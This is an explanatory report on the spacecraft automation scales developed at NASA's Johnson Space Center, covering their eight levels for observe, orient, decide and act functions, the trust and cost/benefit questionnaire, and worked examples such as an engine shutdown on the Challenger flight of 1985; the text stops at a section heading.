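# NASA's function-specific autonomy scales for spacecraft and crewed vehicles

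## What problem did NASA's engineers set out to solve?

Running a crewed spacecraft involves many tasks, from watching tank pressures to choosing a landing site after an engine failure. Designers can assign most of them to a person, a computer, or both. A function-specific autonomy scale is a rating scheme for making that choice separately for each function, meaning a task small enough for an expert to rate on its own, such as predicting propellant use. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston developed a set of these scales in the early 2000s for a crewed vehicle that did not yet exist. By 2005, they had revised the scales into a method called the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT).

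The engineers presented the first version of their scales in September 2003 at a meeting on performance metrics for intelligent systems in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Their paper, *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003), asked, "How autonomous should the system be?" Jeremy Hart designed guidance and control systems. Ryan Proud analysed ascents, and Richard Mrozinski analysed descents and also worked as a Shuttle flight controller. Proud and Mrozinski came from Mission Operations, whose staff did much of the work that a more capable computer would take over.

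Proud and colleagues searched the literature through 2002 and found no standard method for deciding how much autonomy to design into a spacecraft. Researchers tested machines after building them. They ran mobile robots through obstacle courses, had programs play strategy games, and used the Turing test to see whether a computer could pass for a person. A spacecraft designer has to decide before there is anything to test. Proud and colleagues also complained that the literature treated complete independence from humans as every designer's goal. Giving the computer more work takes more money and time during design, but it may make the vehicle safer and cheaper to operate. The people who fly the vehicle also have to trust the computer to do that work.

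### Two words to keep apart

Unlike the 2003 paper, Hart's 2007 master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions*, distinguishes automation from autonomy. The thesis defines automation as the degree to which computer systems can perform a function without human support, and autonomy as the degree to which the vehicle, including its crew, can perform a function without outside support.

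Autonomy and automation can move in opposite directions. An astronaut who works out an engine burn by hand, with the radio dead, gives the spacecraft high autonomy and no automation. If a computer in Houston calculates the same burn and transmits it with nobody checking, automation is high but the spacecraft has no autonomy. The 2003 paper uses "autonomy" for the division of work between human and computer, which the rest of this report calls "automation".

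Proud and his co-authors called the word "autonomous" dangerous because people take it to mean that the computer has complete responsibility. Their own work had convinced them that cost and lack of trust usually limit real systems to an intermediate level of autonomy.

### Who does the work in a crewed mission

Frank (2019), writing in *Artificial Intelligence* at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes four kinds of work during a flight. Monitoring establishes what state the spacecraft is in. Planning sets what it will do and when. Execution sends the commands and checks their results, and fault management determines what has gone wrong and what the consequences are.

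Flight controllers in the Mission Control Center on Earth have traditionally done most of this. On the International Space Station, one controller watches the power system while another watches the station's orientation. One team plans how to turn the solar arrays, another plans the crew's activities, and controllers must reconcile the two plans before anyone carries them out. The crew perform the scheduled activities, and Shuttle crews flew the last stretch before docking largely by eye and hand.

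Software helps both on board and on the ground. The Shuttle's guidance, navigation and control system flew the programmed trajectory, and a laptop program showed the crew their motion relative to the Station and piloting cues. During launch, ground controllers used a program called the Abort Region Determinator to predict which emergency landings or other aborts were still possible, and a human then chose among them.

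NASA works out most of the controllers' decisions before launch, through analysis and simulation, and writes them down as flight rules. Hart counted nine for Shuttle rendezvous, including rules on which navigation sensors to prefer, whether to trust the ground's or the vehicle's calculation of a burn, and when to delay the burn that starts the final approach. Teams rehearse the rules in simulations with people at the consoles, and in most cases follow them precisely in flight. This is a large advantage for anyone hoping to automate the work, because much of the human decision-making is already written down.

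### Why the decisions stayed on the ground

Near Earth, leaving the work to a large team in Houston made sense because radio signals arrive with almost no delay. Frank points out that the arrangement also allowed smaller crews, simpler and lighter vehicles, and cheaper missions. The reasons varied from one programme to the next.

In the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes, computers handled some routine tasks, but crews or controllers sometimes switched even those functions off because they did not trust them. Apollo's designers had slow computers with little memory and no time to develop better ones before President Kennedy's deadline at the end of the 1960s. NASA gave most decisions to flight controllers, and astronauts had to turn to them when something broke, as the crew of Apollo 13 did.

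The Shuttle had no such public deadline, but its budget was tight. Proud and colleagues describe the choice as simple, because any change to the way NASA flew would have cost too much and onboard computers still had limited processing power. Hart describes a more complicated history, in which early design studies gave the Shuttle high levels of both automation and autonomy for rendezvous. As late as 1976, NASA still required the onboard computers to plan a normal rendezvous with little or no support from Mission Control. Budget and schedule problems then limited the computers, and NASA reduced their planning role to the burns that the vehicle's own relative-navigation sensors could support. The variety of early missions added to the difficulty, since one flight might release a satellite and another might pursue a satellite that was not designed to be captured. The finished Shuttle responded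 automatically to many single failures but left combinations of failures to people, and its decision-making functions were the least automated.

NASA intended the Space Station to be better automated than the Shuttle because it has to run continuously. Many of its subsystems run automatically in normal conditions. But engineers found much of the automated software difficult and costly to change, and Hart reports that operators disabled or worked around many functions. He credits some later improvement, including Timeliner, a program for running sequences of commands. NASA thus paid for Station automation that operators did not use, whereas it had given up the Shuttle's automation before building it. A designer who had learned from both programs would want a way to tell in advance which functions were worth paying to automate.

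### The Orbital Space Plane and SMART

The question of how much to automate arose with the Orbital Space Plane, a small craft for carrying crews to and from the Station and bringing them home in an emergency. NASA's *Orbital Space Plane (OSP) Level I Requirements Program Interpretation Document* (2003) required the craft to be able to rescue at least four people by 2010 and provide routine transport by 2012. It was to launch at first on an expendable rocket, take less time than the Shuttle to prepare and fly, and have the lowest possible lifetime cost. The cost requirement gave reasons both for and against automation, since software costs money to write and teams of flight controllers cost money every year.

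NASA also wanted the craft to fly and dock by itself but let a crew take manual control. SpaceRef's *NASA Orbital Space Plane Level 2 Requirements* (2003), an executive summary of the more detailed requirements, gives an uninhabited Station as a case where both capabilities would help. The rescue craft would stay docked for up to six months, plus a margin of three to six months for contingencies. In an evacuation, the crew would have three minutes to get in and seal themselves off from the Station, and the craft would then have to be able to separate safely within another ten minutes.

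Many people still doubted that such a vehicle needed more automation. NASA expected about four crew-transfer flights a year and one rescue every four years, and the doubters argued that with so few launches, and short flights, the human team could handle most problems as they came up. Proud and colleagues had three answers:

- Some decisions on which the crew's survival depends must come in a split second, when a computer may be faster or safer than a person.
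- The planned missions included launching an empty rescue vehicle and bringing it to a rendezvous. In some contingencies the craft would have to launch, rendezvous and land without human intervention.
- The doubters assumed that existing vehicles had no automation, which was false, and nobody could correct the mistake properly without an agreed way of measuring it.

The time argument seems the hardest to rebut. Controllers may still be able to command an empty vehicle by radio, so the absence of a crew does not by itself determine how much the computer must do. The 2003 scales could not represent that choice between ground and spacecraft, and FLOAAT later added a separate five-level scale for it.

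The team's part in the programme was SMART, the Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Replanning Tool. It was a prototype of what they called an autonomous flight management system, software that would take over, where appropriate, the work people then did in monitoring, working out options, choosing between them and issuing commands. They built it to test ideas before a real vehicle depended on them. They divided it into functions so that each could have its own level of automation, and as they started this work, they kept having to ask how high to set the levels.

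NASA did not build the Orbital Space Plane. It cancelled the procurement "in its entirety" in a February 2004 notice published by SpaceRef (2004). NASA carried the rating method over to its next crewed vehicle, the Crew Exploration Vehicle, later named Orion.

### What the team borrowed

The obvious starting point was a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people control remote machines. The scale dates back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which covered undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The NASA team took it from Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics. The last column below gives the team's interpretation of the scale.

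| Level | What the computer does | What the level is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the human does all the work | Lower bound for both |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions | Deciding |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Deciding |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Deciding |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Executing |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then carries it out | Executing |
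| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Executing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Executing |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the human | Executing |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human | Upper bound for both |

Levels up to 4 on the scale describe how much the computer helps choose an action, while levels from 5 up describe how much freedom it has to carry one out. If a flight controller picks a new trajectory without help and the computer then flies it with no chance of a veto, the decision belongs at the bottom of the scale and the execution near the top, so no single level describes both.

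Sheridan's book also discussed what makes people trust a machine, including its reliability, robustness, familiarity and usefulness. Proud and his co-authors considered this discussion the most relevant part of the book for their purpose, although Sheridan had not combined these factors into a theory of when to trust an automated system. Most of his examples involved an operator at a distance from the machine, which fits a controller in Houston better than an astronaut in the cabin.

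In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a remedy for the mixed scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided the work of any human or machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers could automate each stage to a different degree. The NASA engineers had independently sorted SMART's functions in much the same way, into monitor, analyse, decide and act.

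They took their final terms, however, from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the 1970s described how fighter pilots make tactical decisions. The steps in Boyd's loop, usually called the OODA loop, are observe, orient, decide and act. Each function of the spacecraft would belong to one of these four types. Keeping a vehicle on its trajectory, for example, is divided as follows.

| Function type | What it covers | In keeping to a trajectory |
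| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Gathering, monitoring and filtering data | Monitor the vehicle's state |
| Orient | Analysing, predicting and interpreting, to arrive at options | Calculate whether the current trajectory is still sound |
| Decide | Ranking the options and choosing | Decide whether to change it |
| Act | Carrying out the choice, or having authority to do so | Execute the change |

The engineers preferred Boyd's version because it had two features they wanted to keep, one of which was feedback. A decision can lead to a new analysis or a request for more data instead of an action. For example, a controller who distrusts a reading might ask for another before ordering a burn.

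The other was implicit control, meaning a process that keeps running in the background without a new decision each time. On a spacecraft this is guidance, navigation and control, which keeps carrying out its programmed commands until a person or a managing program changes them. In a normal flight, SMART would therefore never have to act. It would complete a loop, ending in commands to the vehicle, only after it observed or predicted something unusual. This idea is narrower than Boyd's, in which implicit control came from a pilot's experience and outlook, but it gave the engineers a clear boundary between the system that flies the vehicle and the one that reconsiders the plan.

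The last influence was Bruce Clough's work on measuring the autonomy of drones. Frost, Goebel and Celaya report that Clough distinguished automatic systems, which do exactly what their programs prescribe, from autonomous ones, which have choices of their own to make. This is a third meaning of "autonomous", and it does not appear in the NASA definitions. Proud and colleagues cite Clough's studies as part of the research behind their own scales, but do not specify which features came from his work. They used eight levels instead of Sheridan's ten and wrote a separate scale for each of the four function types.

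## What do the eight levels say for observing, orienting, deciding and acting?

All four scales run from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 8, where the computer does. The steps in between differ by function type, because handing over the job of watching a gauge raises different questions from handing over engine firing. The table below paraphrases the scales that Proud and colleagues published in 2003. Whoever is "prime" normally does the job, or produces the ranking that takes priority. A "shadow" follows the work and is ready to take over if something goes wrong.

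| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person gathers, filters, prioritises and makes sense of all the data | A person does all the analysis, prediction and interpretation | A person ranks the options with no help | Only a person can carry out the decision |
| 2 | A person gathers and monitors all the data; the computer shadows | A person analyses, predicts and interprets; the computer shadows the analysis and prediction | A person does all the ranking but can use the computer as a tool | A person carries out the decision; the computer shadows |
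| 3 | The computer gathers and displays everything, unfiltered and unprioritised; a person is still the prime monitor | The computer analyses and predicts while a person shadows; the person interprets | Both rank the options; the person's ranking is prime | The computer acts once a person approves |
| 4 | The computer displays everything and highlights what is relevant, without prioritising it | The computer analyses and predicts; a person interprets | Both rank the options; the computer's ranking is prime | The computer acts unless a person vetoes within a preset time |
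| 5 | The computer displays only filtered information, without prioritising it | The computer also interprets; a person shadows the interpretation | The computer ranks the options and displays all results, with reasons | The computer acts unless a person vetoes within a time that depends on the context |
| 6 | The computer gathers, filters and prioritises the information it displays | The computer analyses, predicts and interprets, and displays all results | The computer ranks the options and displays a shortened list, with reasons | The computer acts, informs a person and allows an override afterwards |
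| 7 | The computer does the same work but displays only a sign that the program is running | The computer combines its findings into a result and displays it only in programmed circumstances | The computer ranks the options and displays a shortened list, without reasons | The computer acts, informs a person only if the context requires it, and allows an override afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the same work and displays nothing | The computer produces a result and does not display it | The computer ranks the options and displays nothing | The computer acts and allows no human interaction |

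On the act scale, a person also shadows the computer from level 3 to level 7.

Proud and colleagues group the levels into three bands. At levels 1 and 2, the human is primary and the computer secondary. At levels 3 to 5, the computer works with human interaction. At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently, and the human has less and less access to information and power to override. Hart repeated these bands for FLOAAT in 2007.

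The bands fit the act scale best, and their boundaries are less clear on the other three. On the decide scale, for instance, the person's ranking still takes priority at level 3, which lies outside the band where the human is supposed to be primary. The bands alone would be a poor guide to choosing a level, and Proud and colleagues advise designers to compare each level with its neighbours first.

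### Observing and orienting

For example, the team's list of ascent functions includes a complete loop for propellant. One function determines how much propellant there is, another predicts how much the flight will use, a third allocates it, and a fourth carries out the allocation.

Measuring a quantity counts as observing. At level 1 a person collects every reading and works out which ones matter. At level 3 the computer collects the readings and displays them all for the person to watch. It highlights the relevant ones at level 4 and shows only those at level 5. A person can therefore miss something the computer left out from level 5 onward, although the team describes the bands of levels as reducing human access to information only from level 6. At level 6 the computer also ranks the readings by importance. At level 7 it replaces them with a flag showing that the program is running, and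 at level 8 it removes the flag.

Proud and colleagues point out that filtering out irrelevant data lets a person analyse the rest more often or examine more parameters. But that person then depends on whoever decided which data are relevant. If the software monitors only the total, it may never display a small difference between two tanks, even if that difference is the first sign of a leak.

Predicting propellant use is an orient function, for which the scale separates calculation from interpretation. The calculation might give the amount of propellant left at the end of the ascent, and the interpretation might be that this is too little for the next manoeuvre. At level 2 the person leads the calculation and the computer shadows it. They swap roles at level 3, and the person stops shadowing at level 4. The computer takes over the interpretation at level 5. At level 7 it might display a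 result only when it predicts a shortage. At level 8 it displays nothing, though it could still pass the result to the software that allocates propellant.

### Shutting down a failing engine

Proud and colleagues give engine shutdown as an example of a split-second decision. An observe function predicts that an engine is about to fail catastrophically, and a person or a computer has to turn it off before it fails. Sending the shutdown command is an act function.

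At level 1 only a person can send the shutdown command. At level 2 a person normally sends it, with the computer as a backup. At level 3 the computer prepares the shutdown and waits for approval, so the engine keeps running if the pilot is busy with another alarm. At level 4 the computer allows a fixed time for a veto and then shuts down the engine unless somebody has objected. For an engine close to exploding, the step from level 3 to level 4 may be the most important on the scale, even though both levels lie in the middle band.

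A fixed veto time of ten seconds may be reasonable for a slowly rising temperature but far too long for a pump that is breaking apart. At level 5 the time depends on the context, so the software must estimate how long the engine will last as well as whether it is failing. The scale sets no minimum, so in a split-second emergency the veto time could be shorter than anyone's reaction time. Level 5 would then offer no more control before the shutdown than level 6.

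At level 6 the computer shuts down the engine immediately, informs the crew and lets them override the shutdown afterwards. At level 7 it informs them only if the context requires it, and at level 8 they cannot intervene.

These last three levels make sense for an action that a person can undo, such as closing a valve. A Shuttle crew could not restart a main engine during ascent, so the right to override a shutdown afterwards would have been useless. In that respect an automatic shutdown resembled level 8, but the crew also got an alarm and a red light, as they would at level 6. The scale has no level for an action that the computer announces and nobody can reverse.

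The same difficulty arose when researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, adapted the NASA scales for fleets of uncrewed naval boats. Their paper, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), allows an override after an automatic manoeuvre at level 6 only "where physically feasible". The original scale should include the same qualification.

Their work also shows how easily approval and veto can be confused. In one description of a level 4 design, the system carries out safety-critical actions only after human approval, which is level 3 on NASA's act scale. A more detailed description adds that the system also proceeds when the veto time runs out. An operator who knew only the first description might think that doing nothing would prevent the action.

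Van Tuijn and colleagues also divide the levels at a different point from NASA, whose middle band continues through level 5. They classify the human as "in the loop", or actively engaged in every step, up to level 4. From 5 to 7 the human is "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene, and at level 8 the human is out of it. The two schemes differ on level 5, where the veto time starts to depend on the context. It seems reasonable to treat that as a loss of control, since the operator can no longer know in advance how long there will be to respond.

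### A real shutdown, and a switch

The launch of the Shuttle Challenger on 29 July 1985 had already provided a hard test case. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) describes how the computer controlling the centre engine shut it down less than six minutes into the flight. Two thin platinum wires measured the temperature at the engine's fuel pump. One had already failed, and the computer had classed its reading as bad. The other's reading then rose above the safety limit but stayed within the range that the computer accepted as valid. Engineers later concluded that the sensors had probably failed and the pump had been running normally.

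The Shuttle's software responded by blocking further automatic shutdowns, in case more sensors failed. Flight controllers had the crew re-enable automatic shutdowns once Challenger could reach an emergency landing site in Europe on a single engine. A little over a minute later, it could no longer land there and still dispose of its fuel tank safely, and it now needed both remaining engines to reach orbit. One of the two sensors on another engine failed, and the reading from the second approached the limit. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, called for the crew to block automatic shutdowns again. Challenger reached orbit on two engines.

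Howard had the computer's authority removed before it could act. No level of the act scale covers this, because she did not veto a shutdown during a countdown or override one afterwards. With the automatic shutdown blocked, the people watching an engine would have had to turn it off if it really was overheating. The function had moved almost instantly from near the top of the scale to the bottom, so a designer would need two levels and a rule for changing between them to describe it properly.

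NASA acknowledged at the time that this was a gamble, since people would have had to react as fast as the computer if the temperature rise had been real. The second sensor might not have caused a shutdown anyway. Still, the episode complicates the argument that split-second decisions belong to computers, because the computer was fast enough but had been wrong about the first engine.

### Whose ranking counts

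A decide function ranks the possible actions, such as leaving an engine running, reducing its thrust or shutting it down. At levels 1 and 2 a person does the ranking, with the computer available as a tool at level 2. At levels 3 and 4 the person and the computer both rank the options, and the two levels differ only in whose ranking takes precedence.

Suppose a flight controller suspects a bad sensor and wants to keep the engine running, while the computer ranks shutdown first. Her ranking prevails at level 3, and the computer's at level 4. Everything else could be identical, including the software, the screens and the number of people at the consoles, so an observer couldn't tell the two levels apart until the rankings disagreed.

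The step resembles the one from approval to veto on the act scale, because both make the computer's preference the default. The two steps are separate choices, however, so the level on the decide scale does not determine who has the final say. With deciding at level 4 and acting at level 3, the computer uses its ranking to request an engine shutdown, which the controller can refuse. If acting is also at level 4, the shutdown goes ahead unless she vetoes it in time.

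From level 5 upwards, only the computer ranks the options. It displays the whole ranking with its reasons at level 5, a shortened list with reasons at level 6, the shortened list without reasons at level 7, and nothing at level 8. Narrowing the options to a few was a modest form of help on Sheridan's older scale, at level 3 of 10. It first appears at level 6 of 8 on NASA's decide scale, where it counts as a reduction in what the person sees.

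Losing the computer's reasons at level 7 can matter a great deal. Proud and colleagues describe a computer choosing between two emergency landing sites in Spain, with an engine due to shut down in 20 seconds. The computer ranks Morón first. A human knows that the engine will provide thrust for those 20 seconds and that the secondary engines will then add more, which makes Zaragoza the better site. The computer switches to Zaragoza once the secondary engines light. At level 6, a controller could see from the stated reasons that the computer had left out the extra thrust. At level 7, she would see Morón at the top of a short list and have to work out why.

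### Equal numbers in different columns

Proud and colleagues wrote four separate scales to describe a function's level in more specific words than earlier scales had allowed, and so that the same number could have different implications for different types of function. They warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs, training requirements or other underlying assumptions as a 5 for orienting.

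The engine example shows why the same level can require very different testing and training budgets for different functions. For orienting at level 5, the software interprets the engine data and a person checks the interpretation, so there may still be time to correct an error before anything happens to the engine. For acting at level 5, the software must calculate how long the crew can safely have to veto an action, and the crew must learn to use that window even though its length changes. The crew can lose the engine if either makes a mistake.

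Yet the team also tried to keep the steps between levels roughly the same size across the four columns. The two positions are compatible if "size" means the amount of responsibility that passes to the computer, not the cost of passing it. But the team offered no measurement of step size, and it is hard to imagine one. Moving from level 3 to level 4 on the decide scale changes who prevails when the human and the computer disagree, while the same move on the observe scale adds highlighting to a display. Other engineers might not judge these steps to be similar in size.

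Averaging the four numbers into a single level for a whole vehicle would therefore be a mistake. Two spacecraft could both average 5 even if the software on one interprets all the data but issues few commands, while the software on the other fires the engines using calculations made by people. Comparing numbers within a column is safer, because a higher number there at least means a later step on the same scale.

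Ruscio, Metge and colleagues at Airbus tried to give each number a common meaning in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (2024). Their scales also cover four types of work, with six levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 always means that a person has no automated support, whether they are looking through binoculars or analysing data with pen and paper. This should make the levels easier to learn, but it doesn't make them equally expensive, so NASA's warning about costs and training would apply to the Airbus scales too.

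### The work and the display

A harder problem is that several levels combine the work the computer does with the information people see. On the observe scale, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises the data at levels 6, 7 and 8, and only the display changes. On the decide scale, the computer does all the ranking from level 5 up, and the levels above 5 differ in how much of the result it displays. The orient scale is similar, although the wording at level 7 adds that the computer combines its findings into a single result.

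The observe scale combines how much of the work the computer does with how much information the person sees. It therefore has no level for software that does all the filtering while the screen still shows everything. A designer may well want this, since displaying information does not take any work away from the computer. There is still a case for combining the two, because a person who sees nothing can hardly correct the computer. Removing information therefore also removes human control, even if the division of tasks stays the same.

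The Shuttle's engine temperature monitoring spanned more than one level. The engine's computer sampled each sensor every second, checked for three successive readings above the limit, and discarded readings that failed a plausibility check. This filtering corresponds to level 5 or above. Howard saw the same data as the computer, including evidence of which sensors had failed, so the display was closer to level 3 or 4. Rating the whole function at 3 would ignore the computer's filtering, while rating it at 6 would wrongly imply that Howard saw only filtered data.

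On that flight the display mattered more than the filtering. Howard knew that three of the six temperature sensors on the Shuttle's engines had failed, and the other data from the engine in question looked good. A level 7 display would have shown her a flag whenever the monitoring program was running, as it was when it shut down the first engine.

Van Tuijn and colleagues encountered this mismatch when designing interfaces. They first built one with every step at level 4 and another with every step at level 6. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with increasing time pressure and had no clear preference. The researchers then mixed the levels. For orienting, they specified "Level 6 behavior" with "Level 4 transparency", so the system interprets the data but the operator can still look at an unfiltered view with the important items highlighted. For deciding, they combined the ranking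 rule from level 4 with the explanations from level 6. Two other experts assessed the mixed design, and the evaluations favoured different levels for different steps, depending on the context. Four experts are too few to establish which design works best. Even so, the researchers could describe what they wanted only by taking the work from one level and the display from another.

The Airbus scales partly share this problem. Ruscio and colleagues apply them to a program that calculates the best order for aircraft arriving at an airport. They rate its analysis at level 5, defined as fully automated and "completely decoupled from human", but add that the air traffic controller is informed of the results. The rating is defensible because their definition of this level for analysis concerns whether people can see or change the program's criteria. But the example shows that "display" can refer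 to at least two things, the result and the basis for it. NASA's decide scale separates these at levels 6 and 7, by keeping the list on the screen and removing the reasons, but its observe scale does not distinguish them.

The wording mattered in practice because NASA planned to turn levels into design requirements. Hart describes how engineers on the Crew Exploration Vehicle rewrote requirements to state who had decision-making authority. In one example, the human and the computer would both perform a task, with the computer prime. A software developer could follow that instruction without hiding anything from the crew. But a developer following a requirement written from level 7 of the observe scale would have to take the readings off the screen, even if the engineers had chosen that level only because they wanted the computer to do more of the work.

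## How does the questionnaire turn expert answers into a level?

The scales describe levels of automation but don't help an engineer choose one, so Proud and colleagues wrote a spreadsheet questionnaire for that purpose. They published the version for decide functions. They say it has 35 questions, but the printed form has 33, with 19 about trust and 14 about costs and benefits.

For most questions, the expert picks one of five answers (high, medium-high, medium, medium-low or low) by typing a 1 in the matching column. Each question has a note on its meaning and an example, often from the Shuttle, beside it. The table follows the order of the form.

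| Half | Topic | Questions | What the expert judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Ability | 2 | Whether designers and programmers can cover every possibility before their deadlines |
| Trust | Difficulty | 2 | How much effort the design and the programming will take |
| Trust | Robustness | 2 | How likely an unforeseen situation is, and how well the function could handle it |
| Trust | Experience | 2 | How far computers already perform the function on crewed spacecraft, and whether people have done it alone in flight |
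| Trust | Understandability | 3 | How well a person can grasp the function, know when to override it, and then supply a better answer |
| Trust | Art versus science | 1 | How much a person must guess at what the computer's output really means |
| Trust | Familiarity | 1 | How natural the output will feel to the user |
| Trust | Correctness | 1 | How likely the computer is to give a more accurate answer than a person |
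| Trust | Training | 3 | How much training people need to do the job alone or with the software, and how many test cases would justify full automation |
| Trust | Override | 1 | Whether people must be able to override the computer |
| Trust | Determinism | 1 | Whether the same inputs always give the same output |
| Cost/benefit | Usefulness | 2 | How much the rest of the system depends on the function, and how useful automating it would be |
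| Cost/benefit | Time | 1 | How much time there is to perform the function |
| Cost/benefit | Criticality | 2 | How much the safety of the vehicle and the crew depends on it |
| Cost/benefit | Costs | 5 | Lines of code, design time, programming time, verification, and the skill the programmers need |
| Cost/benefit | Efficiency | 1 | How much automation would help the people or software that use the function |
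| Cost/benefit | Mental workload | 1 | How much thinking it would save a person |
| Cost/benefit | Boredom | 2 | How repetitive and how mundane the task is |

Several of the questions about "trust" concern whether the software will be any good. Others are closer to the everyday meaning of the word, such as the one on familiarity. Its example is a program called SAFM, which rated the Shuttle's emergency landing sites by comparing a single number with 1. Flight controllers and crews knew how to judge aborts by velocity, and they did not trust the unfamiliar number.

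The understandability questions separate noticing an error from correcting it. Suppose a program gives a landing site a score of 15 when the controller expects 0.8. She can probably tell that something is wrong, but she may not be able to work out the right score. If she can't, she can only take the site off the list.

Few of the five answers have a fixed meaning. Code size is an exception, with "low" meaning up to 1,000 lines and "high" meaning more than 100,000. Proud and coauthors call this scale arbitrary because they based it on a few conversations with two colleagues, but they needed some numbers before anyone could answer the question.

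### How the answers count

Whether a "high" answer favours automation depends on the question. A high rating for the designers' ability to get the function right raises the trust limit, but a high rating for the difficulty of the work lowers it. On the time question, a "low" answer favours the computer. Proud and colleagues mixed the directions deliberately because people tend to fill in a questionnaire to get the result they want.

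This should catch someone who marks "high" on every question. It would hardly stop a determined advocate, because several of the notes reveal which way an answer will push the result. For example, the note on boredom recommends automating mundane tasks because bored people make more errors. The spreadsheet also calculates both limits and displays them at the bottom, so an expert could presumably change an answer and see how the result changes.

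Answering yes to the yes-or-no override question caps the result at a level that still allows an override. For example, if controllers must be able to overrule the computer's choice of abort, the recommendation can't reach the top of the scale, even if confidence in the software is high. According to the note on determinism, unpredictable output also rules out a high level. A program that stops after a set time and reports that it found no answer still counts as predictable, provided it does the same thing every time.

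### Why there are two limits

The first version of the tool combined all the answers into one score. The team came to regard this as a major flaw, because whether people trust a program is a separate question from whether its benefits justify the cost of writing it.

The notes on time show how a single score could mislead. During ascent, people on the ground have little time to step in if the software encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. The designers therefore have to foresee more, which is harder, and this counts against automation in the trust half. In the cost/benefit half, the lack of time counts in favour of automation, because a person cannot make a decision within milliseconds. A combined score would partly cancel out these effects, so the function would look like one that nobody felt strongly about.

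Proud and colleagues therefore calculated two numbers. The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the computer with the function, and the cost/benefit limit is the level at which automating it is best worth the cost. They recommend the lower one:

recommended level = min(trust limit, cost/benefit limit)

Designers can build to the lower of the two limits, trust or cost/benefit, or try to raise it. They can try to raise the trust limit through test projects and user education, and the cost/benefit limit by reducing the cost or increasing the benefit. The team expected designers to repeat the assessment as the design, prototypes and tests progressed. Hart, writing about FLOAAT four years later, said that trust is most often the obstacle in practice.

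The cost/benefit number is an optimum, not a limit, since stopping short of it also wastes value. Choosing the lower number makes sense if the value of automation rises steadily up to that point. It may not, because a half-automated function can require both the software and a trained controller, which together may cost more than either alone.

The halves also overlap because experts estimate the amount of testing in both, once as the evidence people would need before trusting the function and once as an expense. A function that is hard to verify gets a lower limit from each half, so a cheaper way of verifying it could raise both limits.

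### Two functions worked through

One of the orient functions for the orbital part of the flight is diagnosing the effect of a degraded system, which means working out what the spacecraft can no longer do when equipment fails. The team noted that the flight rules written by people belong here. The trust limit was 4.71 and the cost/benefit limit was 2.88, so the recommended level is 2.88. On the orient scale, these limits mean that people would trust the computer to calculate the consequences of the failure and perhaps to interpret them, but that it is only worth building software to do the calculation, while a person follows along and interprets the result.

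Training and demonstrations would not change that recommendation, because the cost/benefit limit is lower than the trust limit. The software would have to become more useful, or cheaper to design, write and verify. Proud and colleagues did not publish the individual answers, so readers cannot tell which of these factors mattered most. One of their examples suggests a likely expense. Turning one flight rule into an if-then statement may be simple, but coding all of them takes a lot of effort, especially when some have not yet been written. A finished rulebook would therefore help, as would another automated function that needed the diagnosis as an input. If the cost/benefit limit rose above 4.71, trust would become the limiting factor.

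Trust limits the recommended level for commanding the secondary-engine burns that put the vehicle into orbit, an act function from the ascent. Its trust limit is 6.87 and its cost/benefit limit is 7.13, so the recommended level is 6.87. That is close to level 7, where the computer would start the burn itself and not always inform anyone. Successful tests and better-informed users could raise the recommendation, but only to 7.13. To go higher, the designers would also have to improve the balance of costs and benefits. Reaching level 8 would also require NASA to give up the right to override the burn.

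Levels on the scale are whole numbers, and Proud and colleagues give no rule for rounding scores to them. Rounding the burns' score of 6.87 to the nearest whole number gives level 7, slightly above what people would trust. Rounding it down gives level 6, at which the computer always informs someone. For the diagnosis, which scored 2.88, the choice between levels 2 and 3 decides whether the person or the computer leads the analysis.

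### Weights and calibration

Proud and colleagues mention the weighting and scaling algorithms behind the two limits but do not publish them. However, all 137 cost/benefit limits they list are a whole number of eighths above 1, allowing for rounding. The 14 questions each have four steps between the lowest and highest answer, which makes 56 steps from the answers least favourable to automation to the most favourable. If these steps are spread evenly over the seven-level range from 1 to 8, each is worth 7/56, or one-eighth, of a level. The simplest explanation is that every cost/benefit question counted equally.

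Most of the trust limits fit the same arithmetic with 17 questions instead of 14. That would leave out two of the 19 trust questions, and override and determinism are the obvious candidates because both can act as caps. The results also show signs of caps. Of the 30 observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, and no orient function has one above 6.00. These are the highest levels on the two scales at which a person still sees all the data or all the results, and it is hard to override a function without seeing them. None of this is in the 2003 paper, and other weightings could produce the same pattern.

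If the weights were equal, the diagnosis function would have scored 15 of the 56 cost/benefit steps. It would need 15 more, or about one more step on every question, before trust became the limit. With equal weights, the answer about available time could also change the cost/benefit limit by at most half a level. That seems too little for a factor that can rule a person out altogether in a split-second emergency.

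More seriously, Proud and colleagues had not yet checked that a 5 from the questionnaire matched a 5 on the corresponding scale, as they intended. They planned to check this with test cases. Until then, they wrote, the output could mainly show that one function leaned towards a higher level than another. Hart later built prototypes of two functions to see whether FLOAAT's recommended levels were right.

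This also weakens the rule of taking the lower limit, because comparing a trust score with a cost/benefit score only makes sense if both use the same units. If the trust score were half a level too low, cost/benefit would actually limit the insertion burns, and the designers would be spending money on the wrong problem. An error of that size wouldn't change which limit is lower for the diagnosis function, since its two limits are almost two levels apart.

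### The pilot rating scale behind the form

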